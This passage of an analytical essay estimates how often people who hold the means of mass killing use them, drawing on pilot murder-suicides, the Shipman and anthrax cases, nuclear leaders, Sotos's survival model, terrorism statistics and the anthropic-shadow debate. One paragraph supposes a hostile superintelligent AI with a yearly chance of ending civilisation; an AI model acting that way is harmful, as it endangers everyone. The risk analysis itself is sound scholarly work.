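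IANS's *Air India Crash* (2026) reports that the Indian government told Parliament in July 2026 that the fuel switches' locking mechanism showed no abnormality, though tests on the surrounding control module were still under way. The Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera, citing unnamed sources, has claimed that the final report will call the act "almost certainly" intentional. Hindustan Times' *AI 171 pilot 'intentionally shut fuel switches'* relays the claim and adds that Indian officials did not respond to it. The report was still unfinished at the end of November 2026, and Business Standard's *Ahmedabad plane crash* reports that Indian pilots have asked investigators to examine a 2022 electrical failure on the same aircraft.

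Malaysia Airlines flight 370 vanished in March 2014 with 239 people on board. Kenedi and colleagues mention it only as a subject of speculation, and Malaysian investigators said in 2018 that they could not determine what had happened.

The evidence of intent is much stronger for a flight on which nobody died. On 30 September 2026, a Flydubai co-pilot attacked his captain with the cockpit's emergency axe on a flight to Tel Aviv carrying 172 people. According to NPR's *FlyDubai attacker intended to crash plane into Tel Aviv airport, investigation finds* (2026), a person familiar with the investigation said that the co-pilot meant to crash into the airport and had probably acted alone. The Emirati attorney general has called it an attempted terrorist act, although the inquiry continues. Kenedi and colleagues would have left this case out because they excluded political and religious terrorism.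 An estimate of propensity should include it, because propensity is how often people use the means they hold, whatever their motive.

### A rate per pilot

To turn these cases into a rate, we need the number of pilots. CAE, a Canadian company that trains them, estimated in 2017 that the world had 290,000 active airline pilots. There were far fewer in earlier decades. Commercial flights doubled from 18 million in 1998 to more than 36 million in 2014, so the number of pilots may have roughly doubled too. An average of 200,000 over the 45 years from 1982 to 2026 seems a fair guess, and it gives

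200,000 pilots × 45 years = 9 million pilot-years

| Cases counted | Number | Per million pilot-years |
|---|---|---|
| The three not marked "probable" | 3 | 0.3 |
| Also the three marked "probable" | 6 | 0.7 |
| Also the Flydubai attack | 7 | 0.8 |
| Also China Eastern, Air India and Malaysia Airlines 370, if all three proved deliberate | 10 | 1.1 |

The rate is therefore somewhere between one in 3 million and one in 900,000 per pilot per year. The average number of pilots could easily be wrong by a third, which would shift every row in the same direction. Starting the count in the year of a known case pushes the rate up slightly. Nobody has searched for cases after April 2015 as carefully as Kenedi and colleagues searched for earlier ones.

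This is very low even compared with the suicide rate among pilots. Laukkala, Vuorio and colleagues (2018), in *Copycats in Pilot Aircraft-Assisted Suicides after the Germanwings Incident*, cite a study of 28,000 male cockpit crew in Europe, whose suicide rate was 0.63 times that of comparable people in the general population. Applying that ratio to the American rate of 13 per 100,000 gives about 80 suicides per million pilots each year. So for every pilot who tries to bring down an airliner, very roughly 70 to 250 kill themselves without doing so. The comparison is weak evidence because it mixes populations, but it suggests that most pilots who want to die don't want to kill their passengers.

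Still, the rate isn't zero, and with 300,000 pilots, even the lowest figure in the table implies an attempt about once every ten years. These crashes also make up a larger share of deaths as flying becomes safer in other respects, because better engines and weather forecasts don't stop a pilot who wants to crash. In 2013, a year with few other crashes, the pilot of the Mozambican plane caused 13% of all deaths in commercial airliner crashes.

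### Screening and the second person in the cockpit

Airlines and regulators choose the pilots in this calculation, examine them regularly and try to make sure they don't fly alone. The rate therefore measures how often people use lethal means when others are working to prevent it, and it would presumably be higher without those efforts. The size of the difference is unknown because there is no comparable group of unscreened airline pilots.

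A second person in the cockpit has saved lives. In five of the six airline cases that Kenedi and colleagues found, the pilot seems to have acted once his colleague was out of the cockpit. In the sixth, over Tokyo Bay in 1982, the first officer and the flight engineer wrestled the controls from the captain, and 147 people survived. Kenedi and colleagues also cite a study of smaller aircraft that found the odds of suicide were about 35% lower when a second person was on board. This could mean that a second person's presence deters suicide, or that pilots who have decided to die choose to fly alone.

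After the Germanwings crash, European regulators recommended that two crew members stay in the cockpit at all times, with a flight attendant stepping in when one pilot left. Kenedi and colleagues had doubts about this because flight attendants go through much less medical screening than pilots, one attendant might not be able to stop a determined pilot, and on some aircraft the spare seat is within reach of an axe. The regulators later let airlines decide, and several dropped the rule.

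The Flydubai attack shows that a second person may not prevent an attack but can help stop it. The captain was badly hurt, but he fought back and unlocked the door, and passengers and crew, including off-duty pilots, overpowered the attacker and landed the plane. On the Germanwings flight, the captain was locked out. Airlines had reinforced cockpit doors after 2001 to keep hijackers out, and the co-pilot used the lock to keep out the only person who could have stopped him.

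Screening has similar gaps. Rediff's *Flydubai co-pilot attacked captain with cockpit crash axe* (2026) cites press reports that Oman had barred the co-pilot from flying because of concerns about extremism, and that Flydubai later hired him without a formal check through the Omani government. If so, screening worked in one country and failed when he moved to another. The Germanwings co-pilot hid from his employer that doctors had judged him unfit to work. But in the study by Laukkala and colleagues, six of nine American pilots who killed themselves by crashing had told someone they intended to die, five of them within days of the flight.

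### Doctors and scientists

Doctors also have the skill, the drugs and the trust to kill without help, and their patients' deaths arouse little suspicion. Harold Shipman, whose toll appears in the earlier table, was a family doctor near Manchester who killed patients, most of them elderly women, by injecting them with an opioid. He certified many of the deaths as natural himself. British law required a second doctor to countersign before a cremation, and doctors from a neighbouring practice did so for years, usually relying on what he told them.

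The checks on Shipman failed more than once. A court had convicted him in 1976 of forging prescriptions to feed his own addiction, but the medical regulator let him go on practising. In March 1998 a doctor from the neighbouring practice reported that too many of his patients were dying. The police made a brief inquiry and closed it, and he killed three more people before a clumsily forged will exposed him that summer. He had been killing for 23 years. Unlike a pilot, he could kill only one person at a time, so he had to make the decision more than 200 times.

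If Britain had around 30,000 family doctors during those years, one such killer amounts to a rate of about 1.4 per million doctor-years. The rate for all the world's doctors would be much lower, because very few others are known to have killed on a similar scale. But the known cases are a minimum, because deaths caused by a careful poisoner look like any others.

Scientists who work with dangerous pathogens come closer to the means of mass death. In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at a US Army laboratory, had sent the letters and acted alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. In 2011 a committee of the National Academies, which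 advise the US government on science, reviewed the FBI's laboratory work. It found the genetic evidence consistent with a link to a flask in Ivins's care, but concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores had come from. The committee did not judge whether he was guilty.

If the FBI was right, a screened insider did use a biological weapon, and psychiatrists who later studied his records thought his history should have kept him out of the laboratory. But he doesn't seem to have been trying to kill as many people as possible. The FBI believed he wanted to revive support for his vaccine programme, and the first letters included instructions to take penicillin. If he meant to frighten the country, he had a reason to stop well short of mass death.

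Perhaps 10,000 people a year in the United States have had permission to work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. One attack in 25 years would then be a rate of about four per million holder-years. The rates for doctors and scientists look similar to the rate for pilots, but each depends on a single case, and this comparison includes both professions because one of their members killed.

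### Leaders with nuclear weapons

Only political leaders have had the means to kill millions of people. Leaders of the nine nuclear states have held nuclear weapons for about 500 years in total, counting from when each state acquired them. Harry Truman approved the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, within weeks of the first successful test, and no leader has ordered a nuclear attack since.

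One user in 500 leader-years is 2,000 per million, at least 1,800 times the rate for pilots. This doesn't mean that leaders are that much more murderous. Truman was fighting a world war against an enemy who could not retaliate in kind, and many people around him expected him to use the bomb. He didn't use it in Korea five years later, although the war was going badly and he had many more bombs. By then the Soviet Union had the bomb too, and he had come to see it as a weapon unlike any other. He acted differently because his circumstances had changed, so propensity can't be a fixed trait of the person who holds the means.

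It is hard to say why no leader has used nuclear weapons since 1945. Deterrence must explain part of it, because a leader who attacks another nuclear power risks the destruction of his own country. But the United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons against opponents who had none. Political scientists often attribute this to a taboo, a shared sense that using these weapons would be monstrous. Others think the weapons would have had little military use in those wars, or that leaders feared how rival powers would react.

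A leader with nuclear weapons, like a dictator, is not a lone agent. An American president can order a launch without anyone else's approval, but at least two officers have to act together to launch a missile. This two-person rule prevents one officer from starting a war but gives nobody a veto over the president. The military screens the officers for drinking, drug use and erratic behaviour, but nobody screens the president this way. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him.

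Informal checks have sometimes made up for the lack of formal ones. In the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency, his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to consult him before acting on any unusual order. By some accounts, the captain of a Soviet submarine wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. If these stories are accurate, colleagues and subordinates are part of the reason there have been no nuclear attacks since 1945, which makes that record weaker evidence of what leaders would do if they needed nobody else's cooperation.

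### From hundreds to millions

These cases make it hard to argue that people acting alone are harmless even when they have the means to kill. A few pilots who were able to kill hundreds of people did so, as did a doctor. The capability explanation fits the evidence well at this scale. A defender of the structural explanation can answer that only about one pilot in a million does this each year, and that people with the means to kill many more have been more restrained since 1945.

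But even a small propensity can matter if enough people hold the means. If 300,000 people could each kill 8 million, and were as likely to use that power as the pilots were, there would be an attempt every three to ten years. By Steinhardt's count, events of that relative size have happened about once a decade from all causes. If the attempts succeeded, they would at least double that rate.

That calculation shows how sensitive the total is to the number of holders, but it isn't a forecast, because there are good reasons to doubt that the holders would act at the pilots' rate. The most important is that many of the pilots seem to have wanted above all to die, and their passengers died because they were on board. None of the pilots in the six airline cases aimed at a populated area, which would have killed more people. Someone who wants to die has no need to kill millions, and most people,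 however angry, have family or friends they would want to survive. The propensity to cause mass death should therefore be much lower than the pilots', perhaps by a factor of a hundred or more, though nobody has measured it. Some attackers do want a larger toll, however, as in the alleged plan to hit Tel Aviv's airport.

Killing millions would also probably take months of preparation, whereas a pilot can crash a plane within minutes of being left alone. During those months a person might recover from despair, lose interest or confide in someone. The delay would lower the propensity further, but less than one might hope, because Shipman's resolve lasted for decades and Kenedi and colleagues think that most homicidal pilots planned at least a little.

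However, everyone in these examples was screened. They had to complete years of training and win the trust of an institution, an electorate or a ruling party. If the means of mass death became available to people whom nobody had selected, those people could be more likely than pilots to use them, even if most would never consider it.

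## How much can a record with no lone agent prove?

The rate for airline pilots comes from dividing a handful of crashes by about 9 million pilot-years. The record contains no case of a lone agent causing mass death, and how much that proves depends on how many people had the chance. A surgeon who has never lost a patient is probably very good if she has done 5,000 operations, but may only have been lucky if she has done three.

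### Holders, years and propensity

The number of events to expect is a simple product:

expected events = holders × years × propensity

If 1,000 people hold the means for ten years, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of using them in any year, the expected number of events is one. It is also one if only ten people hold the means and each has a one in 100 chance. A count of events is therefore evidence about the number of people multiplied by each person's chance of acting. Estimating that chance requires separate evidence of how many people had the means.

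John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, used the same ingredients to model how long a civilisation lasts. He published the model in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019) and applied it to AI in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021). He supposes that E people, or other entities, are each able to end civilisation, that they act independently, and that each has the same chance P of doing so in any year. The chance that one of them does nothing for a year is 1 − P, so the chance that civilisation survives for y years is

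C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

The exponent Ey is the number of holder-years. Setting C(y) to one half gives the median lifetime:

median lifetime ≈ 0.7 / (EP)

Sotos considers the collapse of civilisation or human extinction, which is much worse than the death of 0.1% of humanity, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

He assumes two people could trigger a nuclear catastrophe, presumably the leaders of the United States and Russia. For biotechnology, his proxy is the roughly 180,000 people who each wrote at least five scientific articles with "genetic techniques" as a major keyword between 2008 and 2015. He assumes that anyone with such knowledge might be able to create, or at least copy, a plague that ends civilisation. He sets P at one in a million per year, which he thinks is probably too low.

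| Holders (E) | Median lifetime if P is one in a million |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 350,000 years |
| 3,000 | 231 years |
| 30,000 | 23 years |
| 180,000 | just under 4 years |

Nobody in the bottom row is any more murderous than the two people in the top row.

### What a zero can rule out

Statisticians use the rule of three for cases like this. If something has had n chances to happen and never has, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/n. The bound is the probability p at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no event in n chances, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives np ≈ 3 when p is small. For example, if 300 patients have taken a drug and none has had a severe reaction, the drug could still cause severe reactions in 1 in 100 patients. This is only an upper bound, and the true rate could be far lower or even zero.

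Two people have held the means to end civilisation since about 1960, on Sotos's count. That makes some 130 holder-years, and the rule gives

3 / 130 ≈ 2.3% per year

This is at least 20,000 times the rate at which airline pilots crash on purpose. Lowering the ceiling to one in a million would require 3 million holder-years. Two holders would need 1.5 million years to accumulate that many, about five times as long as our species has existed.

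Suppose the 180,000 authors held the means throughout the eight years from 2008 to 2015. That would make 1.44 million holder-years, and with no events in that time, the ceiling would be about two in a million per holder-year. The next table shows how likely a record with no events would be in each case.

| True propensity per year | Chance of no event in 130 holder-years | Chance of no event in 1.44 million holder-years |
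|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | over 99.99% | 87% |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 24% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | less than 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 88% | effectively zero |
| 1 in 100 | 27% | effectively zero |

Two people leave almost the same record in the middle column even if one is a thousand times as dangerous as the other, but a tenfold difference is enough to tell them apart in the right-hand column.

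Even 130 holder-years overstates the evidence, because a leader who didn't start a nuclear war last year probably won't start one this year either. If some leaders are disposed to start a nuclear war and others aren't, the sample is only the 21 or so people who have led the two countries since 1960, and the rule can't exclude one leader in seven being so disposed. Using the leaders of all nine nuclear states gives about 500 leader-years and a ceiling of 0.6% a year, but several of those states have never had enough weapons to end civilisation.

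Another problem is that these leaders need officers to carry out their orders, so they aren't lone agents. As far as anyone knows, lone agents have held the means of mass death for zero years, or very close to it. With zero years of exposure, the rule of three gives no upper bound.

### The same record under both explanations

Bayes' theorem gives a way to say how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. Applied to the two explanations, it reads

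odds after seeing the record = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the record if the structural explanation is true, divided by its probability if the capability explanation is true. A ratio well above 1 supports the structural explanation, a ratio well below 1 supports the capability explanation, and a ratio near 1 barely changes the odds between them.

If the capability explanation is true, nobody had the means to cause mass death alone, so the record was certain to contain no lone agents, however murderous people are. If the structural explanation is true, lone agents would hardly ever cause mass death even with the means, so the same record was nearly certain. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, so the record barely helps us choose between the explanations and shouldn't reassure anyone.

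Allowing that a few people have had the means makes little difference. Suppose the capability side accepts that two people have had them since 1960, and claims that each has a one in 1,000 chance of using them in any year. The structural side puts that chance at one in a million. The probability of a record with no lone agent is then 88% on the first view and 99.99% on the second, a ratio of 1.14. Although the two estimates of how dangerous people are differ a thousandfold, the record would move someone who began with even odds only to 53% in favour of the structural explanation.

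The structural and capability explanations both predict the dozens of wars and famines in the record, so their presence alone doesn't favour the structural explanation. The capability explanation predicts them because armies and governments had the labour and organisation that individuals lacked.

We can still tell the two explanations apart, but the evidence has to come from people who had the means to act, as the pilots did. States are another such group, since they can hire scientists and build laboratories. *The Germy Paradox*, a series of posts about biological weapons, starts from the puzzle of why so few states are known to have had programmes to develop them, and very few since the 1970s, if the weapons are as cheap and deadly as people fear. We can learn something from their restraint about what states want, or about how useful the weapons really are, but much less about an individual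 with a grudge.

### A pair of numbers the record does count against

Sotos's figures for biotechnology can't both be right unless humanity has been fairly lucky. If 180,000 people had the means and each had a one in a million chance of using them, the expected number of civilisation-ending plagues would be 0.18 per year. The chance of none between 2008 and 2015 would be 24%, and if the number of holders stayed the same, the chance of none through the end of 2026 would be about 3%. (This treats survival as ordinary evidence, which is disputable when the event would have left few people to notice it.)

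So either far fewer than 180,000 people have the means, or the average propensity is well below one in a million, or both. We can't tell which from the record, and the two explanations disagree about it. According to the capability explanation, E is too high, and according to the structural one, P is.

A more recent estimate by Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, separates these factors. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) considers "lone wolves", defined as individuals or groups of up to five, who might start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people (range 23,000 to 405,000) could engineer a suitable virus without further help from AI. About 0.3 per million biologists with a doctorate and laboratory experience would try each year, and the rate is ten to thirty times lower for people with less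 training. About one attempt in five would cause such an epidemic. Together these figures give a 0.15% chance of one per year (range 0.02% to 1.4%).

Righetti's number of holders is about half of Sotos's, but the yearly chance is 120 times lower, even though the disaster is much smaller. They therefore disagree mostly about how many people would try and how often they would succeed. At 0.15% a year, the chance of no such epidemic in 19 years is 97%, and even at the top of the range it is about 76%. The lack of any known case fits these figures well, but it would fit figures ten times lower just as well. Six specialists and five experienced forecasters reviewed the estimate and gave a median of 0.1%, but they were also very uncertain and had no more cases to go on.

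### Objections to Sotos's model

The model's weakest part is its use of publications to count people who have the means. Someone can write five papers on genetic techniques without knowing how to make a dangerous virus, let alone one that could end civilisation. Sotos admits that "sophisticated knowledge" has no clear definition, and elsewhere says that only biologists who know how to collapse civilisation should count, but nobody has a list of those people.

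He also considers the objection that knowledge isn't enough without money for staff and equipment, and replies that plenty of people have the money. If a plague cost $50 billion, about two dozen people and families could have afforded it in 2021. If it cost $1 billion, 2,755 could have. If each of those 2,755 had a one-in-a-million chance per year of unleashing it, civilisation's median lifetime would be 251 years. If one of them instead had a 15% chance per year, the median would fall to 4.2 years.

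This reply uses wealth to measure means, but wealth is an incomplete measure too. Aum Shinrikyo had up to a billion dollars, and its biological programme still failed. A billionaire who hires scientists is also no longer a lone agent, because he depends on their cooperation.

In the model, P is the chance that someone actually ends civilisation, so failed attempts make it smaller. One in a million is therefore a much bolder guess than it looks, because it has to cover both the decision to try and the chance of success. With Righetti's success rate of one in five, the holders would have to make attempts at five times that rate. Nobody knows whether any microbe could end civilisation. Sotos calls the idea a reasonable hypothesis that can't be rejected. If none could, E for biotechnology is zero, however many experts there are.

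The model gives everyone the same P, although people differ in how likely they are to kill. Sotos handles this well by counting someone with three times the usual propensity as three people with the usual one, which works as long as nobody's chance is above about 10% per year. The total risk depends only on the sum of the individual chances, so 180,000 people at one in a million each present the same risk as 18 people at 1% each and 179,982 who would never kill. How the risk is distributed still matters a great deal in practice, because the police might be able to find 18 people.

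By the same rule, Sotos counts a hostile superintelligent AI with a 5% chance per year as 50,000 extra biologists. He concludes that people with biotechnology deserve more attention because they are already so numerous that a superintelligence would add little. But this conclusion depends on the publication count. If only two people have the means, adding the equivalent of 50,000 more cuts the median lifetime from about 350,000 years to 14.

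The assumption of independence is harder to defend. Killers imitate one another, and one leader's nuclear attack would make another's much more likely. Shared conditions can also make everyone more or less dangerous at once. Suppose P is the same for everybody and is equally likely to be zero or two in a million. The average is still one in a million, but the chance that 180,000 holders get through eight years without an event rises from 24% to 53%. So if holders tend to act alike, the model gives too short a lifetime for any given average propensity. For the same reason, a quiet period is weaker evidence of safety than it would be if holders acted independently.

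### Evidence from a silent sky

An earlier version of the argument draws on evidence from beyond the Earth. *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (Cooper, 2013) offers an explanation of why we see no sign of alien civilisations. Cooper, a mathematician, argues that any species able to build rockets also has the computers to work out its own genetic chemistry. He predicts that it will do so almost immediately, and that some individual will then use the knowledge to design a pathogen that kills everyone. In Sotos's terms, E becomes so large so soon after spaceflight that no realistic P is small enough to save the species.

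Sotos makes a similar suggestion with numbers. Each median lifetime halves the number of surviving civilisations, so after 80 median lifetimes only one in 2⁸⁰, or about one in 10²⁴, would be left. That would be enough to empty a galaxy. But this kind of explanation works only if almost every civilisation destroys itself. If a galaxy had produced a million civilisations and 99% of them destroyed themselves, 10,000 would remain.

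The silence of the sky has the same weakness as the human record, because it is about as likely whether or not lone killers destroy civilisations. If they had destroyed everyone else, the silence would supply the exposures that human history lacks. A simpler explanation is that there was never anyone else. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) finds that, given how uncertain scientists are about the origin of life and intelligence, it is not at all unlikely that we are alone in the galaxy, or even in the observable universe. If we are, there is no disappearance to explain, and the silence is no reason for pessimism about human survival.

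### Extrapolating from smaller attacks

Perhaps we should start with the thousands of smaller attacks that terrorists have carried out, rather than with the absence of lone agents from the record of mass death. How quickly attacks become rarer as they get deadlier might show how often to expect one larger than any on record.

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) used this approach to ask whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a freak event. They took a database of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, removed the 2001 attack on New York, and fitted curves to the rest. The New York attack killed 2,749 people by the database's count, and the next largest killed about 500.

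One of their simpler calculations uses only the 994 attacks that killed at least ten people. The number of deaths follows a power law, and the share of these attacks that kill at least x people is

(x / 10)^(−1.4)

For 2,749 deaths this is about 0.00038. Multiplying by 994 gives 0.38 expected attacks of that size in 40 years, or about a 32% chance of at least one. In their full method, Clauset and Woodard drew thousands of random samples from the data, fitted a curve to each and averaged the results. They also tried two other types of curve that fit about equally well, and the chance ranged from 11% to 35%. An attack on this scale was therefore not a freak event, and data from before 2001 gave a similar answer.

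They also forecast the chance of at least one attack as large as the attack on New York in 2012–2021. It was 19–46% if the world had about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, as in 2007, 4–12% with 400 a year, and 64–94% with 10,000. The number of attacks plays the same role as the number of holder-years in Sotos's model. With 2,000 attacks a year, ten years without one that large would still be the more likely outcome, so it would hardly refute the forecast.

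The formula's estimates for mass death depend heavily on the curve fitted to the data. For 8 million deaths, about 2,900 times the toll of the largest attack in the data, it gives about one terrorist attack in 7 million years at the average rate for 1968–2007. International attacks made up only 12% of the total, but very deadly ones were relatively more common among them. With the curve that Clauset and Woodard fitted to those attacks, the same calculation gives one in about 66,000 years. The first estimate therefore isn't strong support for the view that terrorists, alone or in groups, are a minor danger.

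A larger problem is that the method treats the size of each attack as an independent draw from the same distribution throughout the period, whoever carried it out and with whatever weapon. Several statisticians questioned this assumption, according to *Editorial* (Paddock, 2013), which introduces a journal discussion of the work. Clauset and Woodard defend it as reasonable for the whole world over a few decades, but think it unlikely to hold in the long term, partly because technology changes. Their data also reflect past efforts at prevention, since the database includes only attacks that someone managed to carry out.

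If the capability explanation is right, the assumption would fail for the deadliest attacks, where it matters most. The curve describes what people did with the guns, bombs and helpers they could get. An attack by someone with a far more powerful weapon would not follow the same distribution. White (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, notes that different processes may produce terrorism of different types and sizes, in which case we may learn little about the largest attacks from small ones.

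White gives an example of how badly past rates can mislead when people are involved. In 1864 no American president had been assassinated, so a forecaster relying on history alone would have expected no assassinations in the next 40 years. There were three by 1901. A forecaster in 1902 relying on the previous 40 years would have expected about five in the twentieth century, but there was one.

The rule of three would have been little more accurate than the forecaster of 1864. Applied to 75 years without an assassination, it would have given an upper limit of 4% per year. From 1865 to 1901, assassins killed presidents at a rate of about 8% per year, twice that limit.

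## Could selection effects be hiding the missing cases?

Past rates can also mislead because some events would leave nobody to count them. If one person had wiped out humanity in 1970, no historians would be left to record it. Anyone who looks back will find a past without human extinction, however likely extinction was, so a clean record may make the world seem safer than it is. This distortion is called an observation selection effect, and it arises when some outcomes leave no one, or no record, to report them. More ordinary effects could also hide lone agents, since historians sort killings into categories, old records disappear, and the police stop some plots before anyone dies.

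### The anthropic shadow

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argue in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the Earth's long survival doesn't show that cosmic disasters are rare. Even if such disasters sterilised a typical region of space every thousand years, the few observers who existed would still find that their own planet had escaped. To avoid this selection effect, they estimated the rate of disasters using the times at which planets form. If disasters were common, most observers should live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. They concluded that such disasters happen at most about once in a billion years.

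Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, turned the worry into a formula. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happens in some period, and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Among worlds that still have people in them afterwards, the share with the catastrophe in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The numerator is the chance that the catastrophe happens and people survive it. The denominator is the chance that people are alive afterwards for any reason. Dividing P by this share gives what Ćirković and colleagues call the overconfidence parameter:

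(1 − P + PQ) / Q

Suppose P and Q are both 0.1, and imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. The catastrophe strikes 100 of them, and people survive on ten. Nothing happens on the other 900, so 910 planets still have people. Only ten of those, or 1.1%, have the catastrophe in their past. The true chance was 10%, so an estimate of 1.1% would be too low by a factor of 9.1.

Ćirković and colleagues consider a supervolcano with a 50% chance of erupting in a million years, where humanity would have a 10% chance of surviving the eruption. In this case, the historical record would lead us to underestimate the chance of an eruption by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero, so they conclude that history can give us no confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of history that nobody could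 observe.

They apply this mainly to natural hazards whose frequency scientists estimate from traces on Earth, such as craters and volcanic ash. The effect is weak where there is evidence from beyond Earth. For example, astronomers can estimate the chance of a collision with a black hole from what they know about our part of the galaxy, which doesn't depend on the Earth having survived.

### Thomas's objection

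In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that these selection effects are essentially irrelevant to estimating risks. He accepts the arithmetic, which uses a known chance of catastrophe to work out what survivors will see. But survivors don't know that chance and have to estimate it from what they see. Their survival is also evidence, since it is much more likely if catastrophes are rare.

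The supervolcano example shows how much the second piece matters. If the chance of an eruption is one in two per period, and people have a 10% chance of surviving each eruption, survivors will typically find eruptions in one period out of 11. Suppose people look back over 11 periods and find one eruption. Should they conclude that the true chance is one in two, 5.5 times the rate they observed? The table compares that hypothesis with a true chance of one in 11, using the same 10% chance of survival for both.

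| | True chance 1 in 2 | True chance 1 in 11 | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1 in 11, by about 280 to 1 |
| Survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 10% | 1 in 2, by about 4 to 1 |
| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1 in 11, by 72 to 1 |

The middle row is the anthropic shadow. It favours the higher chance, but the top row outweighs it. Together, the two rows favour one in 11 exactly as much as one head in 11 coin flips would, because the chance of surviving the one eruption is 10% on either hypothesis and so cancels out. Thomas thinks that people who believe in the shadow look only at the middle row, which he calls a form of base-rate neglect.

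But can people use their own survival as evidence, when they couldn't have observed anything else? Thomas compares two ways of studying a diet. If David looks for ten hundred-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet, he learns nothing from finding that none of them has died of a heart attack, because he would have found such people even if the diet were unhealthy. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for it. Both methods give him ten hundred-year-olds, so whether they are evidence for the diet depends on how he chose them.

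To decide which case humanity resembles, Thomas imagines two people studying the same record of eruptions on Earth. Jack lives on Earth and would not exist if an eruption had ended life there. Jill lives on Mars and would exist either way. Jill could have found the Earth dead, so for her its survival is clearly evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack knows the same history. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and it's hard to see how either of them could learn anything about volcanoes from that. So Jack should reach the same conclusion as Jill.

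In a forum discussion of *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Rose, 2024), Will Howard objected that survivors should ignore their record, but he withdrew the objection after simulating the game he had based it on. In the game, a player draws balls from a jar, putting each one back, and loses if he ever draws a red one. After many rounds, he can either draw once more or accept a fixed 10% chance of losing. Everyone who gets this far has seen only green balls, so anyone who trusts the evidence will draw again, even if many of the balls in the jar are red. In the simulation, trusting the evidence was still the best strategy, because most of the players who got that far had jars with few red balls.

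Burock (2025) argues in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* that uncertainty about how a sample was selected is an ordinary statistical problem and isn't specific to observers.

### Rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Thomas's conclusion still depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist, which philosophers dispute. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) defines the two main rules. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if someone had picked you at random from all the observers who actually exist, past, present and future. Under the self-indication assumption, you reason as if someone had picked you from all possible observers, which favours worlds with many observers.

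The comments on *ssa rejects anthropic shadow too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compare the rules using the Cold War. Suppose 100 planets each go through a cold war, and the wars destroy either 99 of the planets or only ten. Both possibilities are equally likely beforehand, and each planet that survives has as many people after its cold war as before. You live on a planet that survived. How likely is it that the wars destroyed only ten planets?

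- On the self-indication assumption, the answer is 99%, because 90 planets' worth of people would be in your position if cold wars were less dangerous, and only one planet's worth if they were more dangerous.
- On the self-sampling assumption, it is 98%. People living after a cold war would make up 47% of everyone who ever lived in the first case, and 1% in the second.
- If you apply the self-sampling assumption only to people who live after a cold war, it stays at 50%. Everyone in that group has survived, so surviving tells you nothing.

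The shadow appears in full only in the last case. The reference class is the group of people from which you treat yourself as a random pick, and the self-sampling assumption includes no rule for choosing it. In the discussion of Thomas's paper, the economist Philip Trammell says he doesn't think anyone endorses a rule that would produce the full effect. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, found a small effect with a more usual reference class. In his example there are two planets, and the risk per period is equally likely to be 50% or 10%. After a planet survives one period, the chance of the higher risk falls to 36% on the self-indication assumption and 39% on the self-sampling assumption. Trammell argues that even this difference arises because the self-sampling assumption favours worlds with fewer people from the start, not because of the shadow.

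So Thomas seems to be mostly right, and on the usual rules survival is evidence of safety. This supports the earlier calculation that treated years without a civilisation-ending plague as evidence against Sotos's figures. Someone who accepts the narrow reference class would have to reject both that calculation and the 2.3% ceiling on the yearly chance that a leader ends civilisation.

### The empty range between hundreds and millions

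The dispute over the anthropic shadow hardly matters for lone agents. An attack that killed more people than any known lone killer has, but fell short of mass death, would still leave more than 99.9% of humanity alive to record it. The need for survivors therefore can't explain why the record has no lone agents who killed 50,000 people, or a million.

The formula gives the same answer. An event that kills 8 million people has almost no chance of ending humanity, so Q and the overconfidence factor are both very close to 1. Even if we generously let Q be the share of people who survive, the effect is small. The Black Death killed 27% of humanity, so Q would be 0.73, and with P at 0.1 the factor would be only 1.33.

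Historians would probably have noticed, too. In *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb collected 565 conflicts from the last two thousand years, most of which killed more than 3,000 people. They assume that they are missing many smaller ones, but find it implausible that historians overlooked a conflict with a million casualties. Historians could more easily have missed who caused the deaths. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 closely resembled strains from the 1950s, and many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, but nobody has established how it began spreading. Someone who released a disease on purpose might likewise never have been identified, even if the deaths were recorded.

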